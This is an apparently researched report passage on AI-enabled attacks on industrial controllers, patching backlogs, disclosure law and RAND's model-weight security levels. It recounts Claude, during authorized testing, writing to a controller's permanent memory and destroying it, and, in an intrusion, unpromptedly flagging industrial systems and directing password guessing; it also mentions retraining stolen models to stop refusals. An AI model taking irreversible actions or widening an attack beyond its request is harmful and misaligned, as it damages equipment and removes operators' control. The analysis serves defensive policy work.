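| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Success rates varied widely between models around the 31% average. GPT-5.5 accounted for half of all the successes. Once it had changed a relevant value, it reached the goal in 38 of 40 runs (95%), so the controller's resistance rarely stopped it. The other four models together reached the goal in 37 of 97 such runs (38%). DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, did much worse than GPT-5.5 but still succeeded 14 times.

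Agents also did better with more information about the process. In a separate comparison, agents that had changed a relevant value reached the goal 44% of the time with a basic view of the process and 64% of the time when they could also see its intermediate states. An attacker who has broken into an operator's console might have the fuller view, but one who can reach only the controller might see less than the basic view shows.

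PLCBench differs from an attack on a real plant in several ways. A real attacker would first have to get into the plant's network, which is often the hardest part. The liquid and heat were modeled with a simple simulation, which leaves out leaks, sticking valves and much else. Each test used a single controller, so there was no separate safety system to shut the process down and no operator to notice a rising level. The goals were also fairly mild, since a tank at 86% hasn't overflowed. On the other hand, the agents had only an hour, and GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models.

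The agents also didn't need a vulnerability. They used the same read and write commands that a plant's own systems use, and the controllers accepted them. Finding and fixing more flaws in controller software would not have stopped the agents.

### Moving an exploit to another controller

An attacker who does use a vulnerability can gain more control than these commands allow, but the work is harder. In September 2026, Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, tested how much an AI model could help. Its researchers already had an exploit for one WAGO controller and wanted it to work on a similar one. Both controllers contained a file-transfer server that doesn't check the length of a username. This flaw has been public since 2021 and is in a component that several manufacturers use.

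The unmodified exploit didn't work on the second controller because the program's functions and data were at different memory addresses. The researchers gave Claude the exploit, the second controller's firmware and access to the controller itself. No source code was available, and nobody could watch the program's memory while it ran.

Claude fairly soon produced a message that crashed the controller, but getting the controller to run an attacker's code took much longer. Claude pursued false leads, examined unrelated code and repeatedly filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a larger one. They also showed it where the program copied the username and helped it reconstruct parts of the code. Claude then worked out that the controller was erasing the attacker's code before it could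 run, and found a way around this. A Forescout vice-president told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how.

The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model use, excluding the researcher's time, the earlier failed sessions and the equipment. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could probably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

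Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to write two harmless programs that made the controller send network messages. The researchers then asked Claude to plan a program to control the device remotely. While testing one version, Claude wrote to the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

Destroying a controller may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a pumping station, though Forescout treats this result as a failure, and it would be one for a spy who wants to stay hidden. The result is also a warning to defenders who let agents test live equipment, because Claude broke the controller while doing authorized work.

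The experiment covers one exploit and one pair of similar devices, so it can't provide a success rate. It also used models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than Mythos Preview in the ExploitGym tests, so a stronger model would probably need less help with a controller too. No published test shows how much less.

### Attacks on real utilities

SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* summarizes the clearest account of AI use in an attack on a utility, an investigation by the industrial security company Dragos. In January 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organizations. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data.

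While surveying the network, Claude found a server with a management interface for industrial equipment, though the attacker had not asked it to look for such systems. Claude classified the server as a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended guessing its password. It collected likely passwords from the vendor's documents and other public sources, then directed two rounds of automated login attempts. All failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data.

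Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached any control system. It also found that Claude's tools were neither new nor especially sophisticated, although Claude had produced in hours what would otherwise have taken days or weeks. The most worrying part is that Claude recognized the industrial system. An attacker who knows nothing about waterworks might have overlooked that server, so a model that can explain its importance removes some of the protection of obscurity. But Claude didn't look for a new flaw in the interface, and it failed to get in because the password wasn't on its list.

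Attackers did much more damage in the United States in 2026, apparently using simpler methods. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked drinking-water and wastewater utilities in 12 states. They changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, so some utilities briefly suspended water service or had to deal with sewage floods. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, the attackers targeted controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Neither account of these attacks mentions AI. ITPro also reports that the US National Security Agency warned in August of an active threat against Siemens controllers, but it gives no details of the attackers' tools, so the warning is at best weak evidence that attackers are using AI-written programs against controllers.

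These attacks call for different defences from the flaws in DCMTK and libIEC61850. A utility can take a controller off the internet and set a strong password without waiting for anyone to release a fix. These steps protect against human attackers and against agents like those in PLCBench, which need only a connection and some time. A newly discovered flaw like those in libIEC61850 may let an attacker crash a server without a password. The attacker still has to reach the server, so a well-separated network helps in both cases.

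For now, AI probably increases the danger most for equipment that is already exposed online. An attacker who found an unprotected controller used to need some knowledge of its protocol and the process it controls to do more than change settings at random. GPT-5.5 worked out enough of both in most of its PLCBench runs, though the processes were simulated.

Newly discovered flaws may become more important as the models improve. Agarwal cites a May 2026 report in which Google's threat intelligence group said state-linked attackers were asking AI models to search device firmware and protocol software for flaws that can be exploited without a password. These requests aren't evidence that the attackers found any.

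### Cars, aircraft and implanted devices

There is no comparable public evidence for cars, aircraft or implanted devices such as pacemakers. The medical evidence above is about software that stores and sends images and schedules, not software that delivers treatment. No published test appears to show an AI agent taking control of an infusion pump, a car's brakes or an aircraft's flight controls.

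Some of the results probably carry over to these products anyway, because the products also contain old C code, shared libraries and programs that read messages from outside, and models are good at finding mistakes in such code. Whether an agent could use a mistake to injure someone is much less clear. A car's brake controller usually sits behind other computers, and an attacker may have to get through each of them. Pacemakers mostly communicate over short distances. Aircraft software has to pass far more testing than a typical open-source library, though that testing is mainly meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

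The lack of evidence doesn't show that these products are safe, because they are hard for outsiders to study. The source code is usually secret, the equipment is expensive, and an experiment can destroy it, as Forescout found with a fairly simple controller. Manufacturers can test their own products but have little reason to publish the flaws they find. A version of PLCBench with a real infusion pump and a simulated patient would provide direct evidence without putting anyone at risk.

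## Are flaws being fixed as fast as they are found, and what would speed up fixes?

Companies that search their own code with AI are fixing many more flaws than before, but open-source maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that AI companies send them. A hospital or utility that depends on an open-source library has no patch to install until its maintainers fix the flaw.

From January to October 2026, software makers and other organizations published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly number almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

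It is hard to tell how much of this increase is due to AI. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's records list an AI system as the finder, but most records don't list any tool. A better clue is who published the records. Makers and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew to more than 1.3 times the previous year's. Third parties, such as researchers and bug-bounty programs, issued only 1.6 times as many records as a year earlier. Makers have always had access to their own code, so better tools most likely explain the jump. Changes in how a few large organizations report flaws may also have contributed, since six of them account for two thirds of the increase.

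From July to October, 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old turned up per month as in 2025. This matters for industrial equipment, which often runs old code. However, outside the Linux kernel, the flaw's age is known for only 2% to 3% of records.

### How long fixes take, and how many flaws stay open

The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from researchers, reports them to the products' makers, and gives the makers 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. Chrome's developers were faster in 2026, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days and flaws whose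 reports credit an AI system in 16 to 26 days.

The median time to fix a flaw can stay steady while the backlog grows, because it counts only fixed flaws. Suppose a maker receives 100 reports in one year and fixes 90 of them, in about 100 days each. The next year it receives 400 reports and again fixes 90 of them at the same speed. The median is still about 100 days, but 310 flaws from that year remain open.

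The share of reports that lead to a fix is therefore more informative. Lbath and colleagues compared programs by how their reports reach the people who can change the code.

| Program | How the reports arrive | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
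| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot (Linux kernel), 2019–2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

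Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. AI didn't create this gap. Years earlier, syzbot, an automated fuzzing system, was already sending kernel developers more reports than they could handle. The programs also differ in the severity, age and validity of their reports, so careful selection can't explain the whole difference. In Anthropic's two rows, for example, an outside check may well have made maintainers more willing to act, but the unchecked reports were also less urgent. In May, Anthropic's model rated only 175 of the 1,129 unchecked reports sent by then as high or critical severity.

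### Anthropic's patch counts

In its May update, Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and that 75 of them (14%) had been patched. It gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Some fixes appear without an advisory, so Anthropic may have missed them. Many maintainers were already overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

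Anthropic's November total covers all severities, so it can't be compared with the 75 out of 530. A message to the oss-security mailing list records the comparable figures from Anthropic's dashboard on 22 May.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

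The share of reports patched doubled, but the number of open reports tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unchecked reports must be false alarms or duplicates. But Anthropic says it has also held back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings those firms reviewed.

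Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them also own the code. Businesses used Anthropic's scanning product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, mostly in their own software. Microsoft's monthly update covered a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026 and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). These companies can assign paid engineers to fix flaws and don't have to persuade a volunteer that a flaw is real.

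These figures don't measure whether anyone has installed the fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025. The median time to install a patch grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Plants and hospitals are probably even slower, for the reasons given earlier.

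### Are attacks coming faster?

CERT-EU warns that exploitation now "typically occurs before a patch exists". It relies on an estimate in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google Cloud's incident-response business Mandiant, that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability is minus seven days. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity's (2026) analysis for VulnCheck, also reports a speed-up, from a median of 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no change since 2022, but their result is compatible with the others because the studies measure different things.

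| Source | Measured from | Measured to | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Those listed within 90 days of the record | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Garrity | CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
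| Google Cloud | Patch | First observed exploitation | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |

Mandiant's figure is a mean, and a few long-running zero-day attacks can pull a mean below zero. Suppose attackers first exploit four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 20 days after the patch, and a fifth 73 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although exploitation followed the patch in four of the five cases. The figure therefore shows that zero-day attacks have a large effect on Mandiant's mean, but not that exploitation "typically" comes before the patch.

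Most of the decline also came before AI could have caused it. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. That drop accounts for 58 of the 70 days. The mean then reached minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

VulnCheck's median includes flaws that were already years old when someone first observed an attack on them. If fewer such flaws join the list in one half-year, the median falls even if attackers exploit new flaws no faster than before. Garrity's other figures suggest that something like this happened. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, similar to the comparable cohorts of 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. That share was 23.6% in 2024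 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), so 2025 looks more like an unusual year than the start of a trend.

A weakness of the preprint's measure is that it depends partly on how quickly victims notice attacks and CISA reacts, because CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack. The result also depends on which flaws are counted. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, also used CISA's list and reported that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Lbath and colleagues left out flaws listed more than 90 days after their record, which lowers the median and makes it less sensitive to old flaws.

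Attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws that AI finds. Garrity matched 1,061 of these flaws against VulnCheck's records and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities published in that period.

By mid-2026, attackers were probably not exploiting new flaws noticeably sooner than before. This is only moderately reassuring, because demonstrations show that they could. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours, and an Epoch AI test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases from public information. GLM-5.3 came out in August, but the preprint's data on attacks cover only flaws published up to mid-July, so they would not show any effect of that model on real attacks.

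In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that other zero-days developed with AI were probably already in use. Lists of known attacks can't confirm or refute this, because some attacks go unnoticed.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

CERT-EU argues that the same tools are easier to use for attack than for defence. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard a hundred failed attempts, while a defender has to check every finding and fix each real one without breaking anything. Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* points out that financial incentives add to the imbalance. A criminal can make millions from one ransomware attack, but the benefit of fixing an open-source library is spread over all its users, each of whom can wait for somebody else to pay.

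Defenders also have advantages. They have the source code, they can search it before release, and one fix protects every user who installs it. Anthropic expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run. Garrity also thinks giving defenders access to the strongest models will probably help them more than it helps attackers. Makers' own CVE records have grown faster than those of third parties, which fits this view.

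The disagreement depends largely on how many flaws are left. Suppose the pumping station's controller has 50 vulnerabilities, and an attacker's search has a 20% chance of finding each of them. With all 50 open, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the maker fixes 40, the attacker's chance is still about 89%:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

It falls to 36% only when two flaws are left. If new flaws keep turning up as fast as the maker removes old ones, fixing them one at a time will never make the controller safe.

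But this calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. In practice, similar models tend to find the same ones. If the maker searches first with a model as good as the attacker's, its 40 fixes will probably include most of the flaws the attacker would have found, and the benefit is much larger than calculated. The maker has to repeat the search when a better model appears.

Older research is mixed on whether software runs out of flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in the rate of flaw discovery in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Their own data show no sign of flaws running out so far, since the number of records was still rising in October. Some practitioners nevertheless expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code.

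For a plant or hospital, the time it takes to install a fix may matter more than how good attackers or defenders are at finding flaws. A browser that updates itself within days gives attackers little time to study the patch and exploit the flaw it fixes, but a substation may wait months for its update. AI could therefore make browsers safer and substations less safe.

### When several people find the same flaw

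The assumption behind 90-day disclosure, that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, becomes weaker when many groups scan the same popular libraries with similar models. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw during the 90 days, the chance that at least one does is about 40%:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date in October 2026. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, since anyone with a similar model may find it too.

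Treating a flaw as public lets developers discuss it openly and fix it sooner, and lets users know they are at risk. This works less well for industrial products. If the details of a relay's flaw are published before its manufacturer has a tested update, utilities can't do much except restrict access to the relay. But keeping the details private for longer protects utilities only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves. The right deadline depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw and how quickly users can act on the information, so the same deadline is unlikely to suit both browsers and relays.

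For now, Anthropic has kept the usual period, publishing details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) covers open-source software and closed software that the company has permission to study. In July, Garrity criticized Anthropic for publishing nothing on more than 150 findings that had passed their deadlines, and noted that its public ledger had not grown since May. By November, the ledger had grown from 1,611 entries to 7,349, and Anthropic was publishing details of findings whose deadlines had passed.

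While a fix is pending, an interim advisory can help operators by naming the affected product and explaining how to protect it, for example by switching off a file service or blocking a network port, without giving the technical details. CERT-EU recommends network segmentation and temporary access restrictions for operators who can't patch immediately. Nobody seems to have measured how much interim advisories reduce attacks. They also carry a risk, because attackers can point their models at the file service an advisory names. That risk is small once a maintainer has published the corrected code, because attackers can already study the change. The corrected code for libIEC61850 was public more than two months before CISA's advisory, while operators still lacked the information.

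### Which remedies have good evidence?

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed remedies as strong, moderate or weak. A strong remedy has a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organization or over several years. A moderate remedy has some measured result on real software. Neither grade can rest on a vendor's reports alone. All other remedies are graded weak, which may only mean that nobody has measured them.

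| Remedy | Best result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 | Strong |
| Smaller attack surface | Removing unneeded parts of an operating-system kernel cut the exposed code by 50% to 85% | Moderate |
| Compartmentalization | After Chrome separated websites from each other, reports of one kind of flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months | Moderate |
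| Scanning one's own code | Three vendors released many times more fixes | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | Half of the vulnerable computers had the patch after 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates | Moderate |
| Automated library updates and component lists | Projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and 3% broke the build; no result for the lists | Moderate |
| Isolating systems that can't be patched | None measured | Weak |

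None of these studies tested a remedy against attackers who use AI. The older methods probably still work, because a memory-safe language prevents an overflow whether or not the attacker uses AI.

A real decline in Android's memory-safety flaws is much more plausible than a fall only in their share of all flaws. If their number had stayed the same, the number of other flaws would have had to grow almost thirteenfold to produce this drop in share. Android's developers achieved the decline mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages. That is a good plan for the next generation of pump controllers, but it doesn't repair those already installed. Translating old code is still difficult. So far, language models have converted programs of at most a few thousand lines from C to Rust, a memory-safe language.

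Removing code or blocking access to it can help sooner than fixing individual flaws. If a controller never uses its file service, switching the service off keeps attackers from exploiting any flaw in it, including those nobody has found. One vendor used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach in OpenSSH, a common remote login program. In a plant, somebody first has to check that no maintenance procedure depends on the feature.

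Compartmentalization limits the damage from flaws that remain in software. For example, a pump's software can run the code that reads network messages in a separate process that has no permission to change pump settings. An attacker who exploits an overflow in that code might then stop communication without gaining control of the pump. Old controllers often can't separate programs like this, so their owners have to divide the network instead, with a firewall between the controllers and the office computers.

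Makers should scan their own products, because they can fix what they find. The evidence for this is the number of fixes released, which doesn't show how many flaws remain, but makers at least avoid the long queue that outside reports face. For flaws in other people's code, Lbath and colleagues advise finders to send only confirmed reports and to include a proposed fix. Anthropic's backlog seems to support their other recommendation, that funders spend more on reviewing reports, writing patches and adapting those patches to older versions than on finding more flaws.

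A software bill of materials lists the libraries inside a product. A hospital with these lists could search them for DCMTK on the day an advisory came out, instead of asking every supplier. The lists don't show whether a product uses the vulnerable part of the library, so the supplier would still have to confirm that.

### What the law requires of makers and operators

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and the deadline for full compliance is 11 December 2027.

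Since September, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Manufacturers don't have to file these reports for flaws that nobody has exploited, which excludes most of the thousands found by AI scanning programs like Anthropic's.

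From December 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely and keep a component list that covers at least the top-level libraries. They must fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. Manufacturers who find a flaw in a library must report it to the library's maintainer and share any fix they have written. Sharing fixes could ease the shortage of patches by having paid engineers work on open-source code.

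The Act has two important gaps for safety-critical software. It excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own EU rules. It also exempts products sold before December 2027 from its design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, although the reporting duty still applies. A controller bought in November 2027 and used for 15 years could run until 2042 without meeting the design requirements.

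In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since 29 March 2023, companies applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a device have had to include a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's commercial and open-source software components. They must release updates on a regular schedule, and must release additional updates outside that schedule for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The section covers devices already on the market only when a change to the device requires a new application.

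FDA guidance from 2016 has more specific deadlines for flaws that create an unacceptable risk to patients. Under the guidance, makers should tell customers and suggest interim protection within 30 days, and deliver a tested fix within 60. Sixty days is about half the median time in the Zero Day Initiative's sample. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who follows it can avoid a formal report to the agency if the flaw has not caused death or serious injury. Section 524B doesn't require hospitals to install the fix.

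IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, covers operators as well as product makers. To comply with one part, product makers must receive reports of flaws, assess them, and test and deliver updates. Other parts cover the operator's security program and patching, and how to divide a plant into zones with controlled connections between them. The series is voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires it, and it doesn't set one deadline for all patches.

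IEC 62443 also defines four security levels, which are easy to confuse with RAND's SL1 to SL5 because both are abbreviated "SL". The IEC levels describe the attacker an industrial system should withstand, whereas RAND's describe how well a company protects a model's weights from theft.

| IEC 62443 level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
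| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, knowledge of industrial systems and high motivation |

AI weakens the distinction between SL 2 and SL 3. PLCBench's tests on real controllers suggest that an attacker with only general skills can now get some of the industrial knowledge from a model. An operator who chose SL 2 because few local criminals understand controllers should probably reconsider.

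US federal agencies face stricter deadlines than private plants. Garrity notes that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, calls for patching within as little as three days when a flaw is under attack, easy to exploit automatically, or exposed to the internet. Few plants could safely test and install an update that quickly. A realistic rule for them would be to isolate the equipment within three days and patch it at the next safe opportunity.

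### RAND's proposal for infrastructure software

RAND's August paper on infrastructure software proposes a series of technical meetings, each on a four-to-six-week cycle. Practitioners from different sectors would examine what AI can currently do in code analysis and review the results of programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. They would then write concrete guidance for infrastructure operators that want to start using AI to assess their software. The proposal draws on a literature review and discussions with more than two dozen experts.

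The short cycle makes sense because advice about models can become outdated within months, and a conventional standard takes years to revise. Operators are limited in what they can do with the results, though, because a water utility that finds a flaw in a purchased controller still depends on the maker to fix it. The meetings would help more if makers took part and committed to handling the reports, and if the guidance explained how to protect equipment until a fix is available.

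Small utilities may not have anyone to carry out such an assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST 2026) has separately started preparing guidance for infrastructure operators, many of whom it calls "cyber-poor". CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that the US government do more to help companies identify and patch the most important vulnerabilities, and act as a clearinghouse for priorities and guidelines. The paper also calls for every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within a few months. That is enough time to take a controller off the internet or change its password, but replacing equipment with a 15-year service life will take much longer.

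## How strongly should developers protect model weights?

The fixes described above take anywhere from days for a browser to months or years for a substation. Operators have that time only if attackers don't get the strongest models first. A developer can refuse to sell such a model to an attacker, but that does little good if the attacker can copy the weights. These are very large files, and the developer can't get a stolen copy back.

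### Why a model that finds zero-days is worth guarding

A model that finds zero-days is valuable to spies and criminals, and stealing one can cost much less than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, almost eight times the maximum budget it assumes for a routine state hacking operation. It is less clear how many attackers would try, since criminals can instead download an open-weight model or buy access under a false name. When RAND wrote, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked, and the press had reported leaks at Meta and Mistral. There may have been others, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

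Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model running on someone else's computers is also hard to monitor, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes about open-weight models. To run stolen weights, according to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at a task would cost less than $12.50.

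Newer models may cost more to run, and they need specialized servers. A thief would also have to build a harness and might have to retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests. These obstacles could delay a small criminal group but would hardly slow a state.

Models that find software flaws may also make it easier to steal models. An essay by some of the RAND report's authors, published by the US think tank IFP, warns that AI will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. Such an attacker might use a weaker, publicly available model to find a way to steal the strongest one. This is the least certain part of the argument. Developers can search their own systems with their best model before anyone outside has it. Attackers can also get in without software flaws, for example by bribing an engineer, and a model that writes exploits doesn't make that easier. There seems to be no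 public test of how much AI would help someone steal a frontier model.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's framework is based on published cases and interviews with more than 30 experts. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to what they can put into a single operation. RAND gives these upper limits:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
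|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State agency, in a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 even though a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars to spend on the theft. It does so because stopping someone who already has access takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal group.

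RAND then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. They range from stolen passwords and tampered equipment to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored each vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) by how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed using it. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. Tricking employees, for example, scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for criminal groups. Planting a spy among job applicants scores 1 for every class up to OC3 but 5 for OC5.

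These are rounded expert judgements, so a score of 4 doesn't mean an 80% chance. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, espionage and what the strongest states can do, which matter most at the top of the scale.

Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. RAND also describes a benchmark system for each level, with the minimum measures it thinks necessary. The benchmarks are guidance for security teams, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

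### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of ordinary good security practices, such as installing software updates promptly, encrypting data and requiring more than a password to log in. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers. Neither level is meant to stop insiders. The higher levels add measures specific to model weights.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, on dedicated machines | Isolated from other systems | On a completely isolated network |
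| Access | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialized hardware | Supervised for everyone |
| Data leaving | Monitored by people and software | Limited by hardware | Most communication disabled in hardware |
| Staff | Insider threat program | Stricter program with occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for those who handle sensitive material |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

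Central storage comes first because a thief could bypass every other protection by stealing a forgotten copy from a research server. Employees then use the model through restricted interfaces, which let them send it questions or run approved experiments but have no command that returns the weights. More than one person has to approve sensitive steps.

The weights are most exposed while the model is running. An ordinary server decrypts them into its memory, where an intruder with administrator rights can read them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. That hardware can also prove that it is running approved software before it receives the weights. RAND's experts strongly supported this technology, but RAND judged in 2024 that it wasn't ready for production.

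A limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. Copying an invented model of 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds

A thief who can compress the weights needs less time, but even 50 days gives the developer a good chance of noticing. But customers need data too, and a popular service that sends them a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, transmits as much data as the whole model in under six days. The developer could divide the service among 100 separate sites, each with a hundredth of the limit, so that a thief who controlled only one site would need about 19 months. The need to serve customers may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely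 useful with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and wouldn't stop a thief.

### One zero-day against five levels

An attacker might find and exploit an individual zero-day, such as one in the remote-login program that a developer's employees use. RAND scores this kind of attack 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3 and 5 for both classes of state operation.

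At SL1, installing updates promptly doesn't stop a zero-day attack because there is no patch yet, but RAND doesn't expect an amateur to have a zero-day. An SL2 developer pays outsiders to report flaws, so one of them may find the flaw before the attacker does. If none does, the attacker still has to get the encryption keys from a separate system that logs every sensitive action, and an opportunist may give up.

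An SL3 developer assumes that attackers have zero-days, so it keeps no weights on the server behind the login program. The weights are on dedicated machines that accept only a few simple kinds of request. An attacker who takes over the server still needs another flaw in the small, carefully checked program that handles those requests. The server and the dedicated machines shouldn't share an operating system, because one zero-day might then defeat both, just as one flaw might defeat a plant's two identical controllers.

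RAND assumes that state agencies can have many zero-days at once, so at SL4 the developer no longer relies on software alone for the most important protections. An attacker with full control of the server still faces encrypted memory and a physical limit on outgoing data. The developer's own team also searches for zero-days. At SL5 the flaw in the login program doesn't get the attacker to the weights, because they are on a network with no outside connection. But RAND gives the strongest states a score of 4 for getting into such isolated networks, so SL5 also requires strict control of suppliers and regular inspection of devices.

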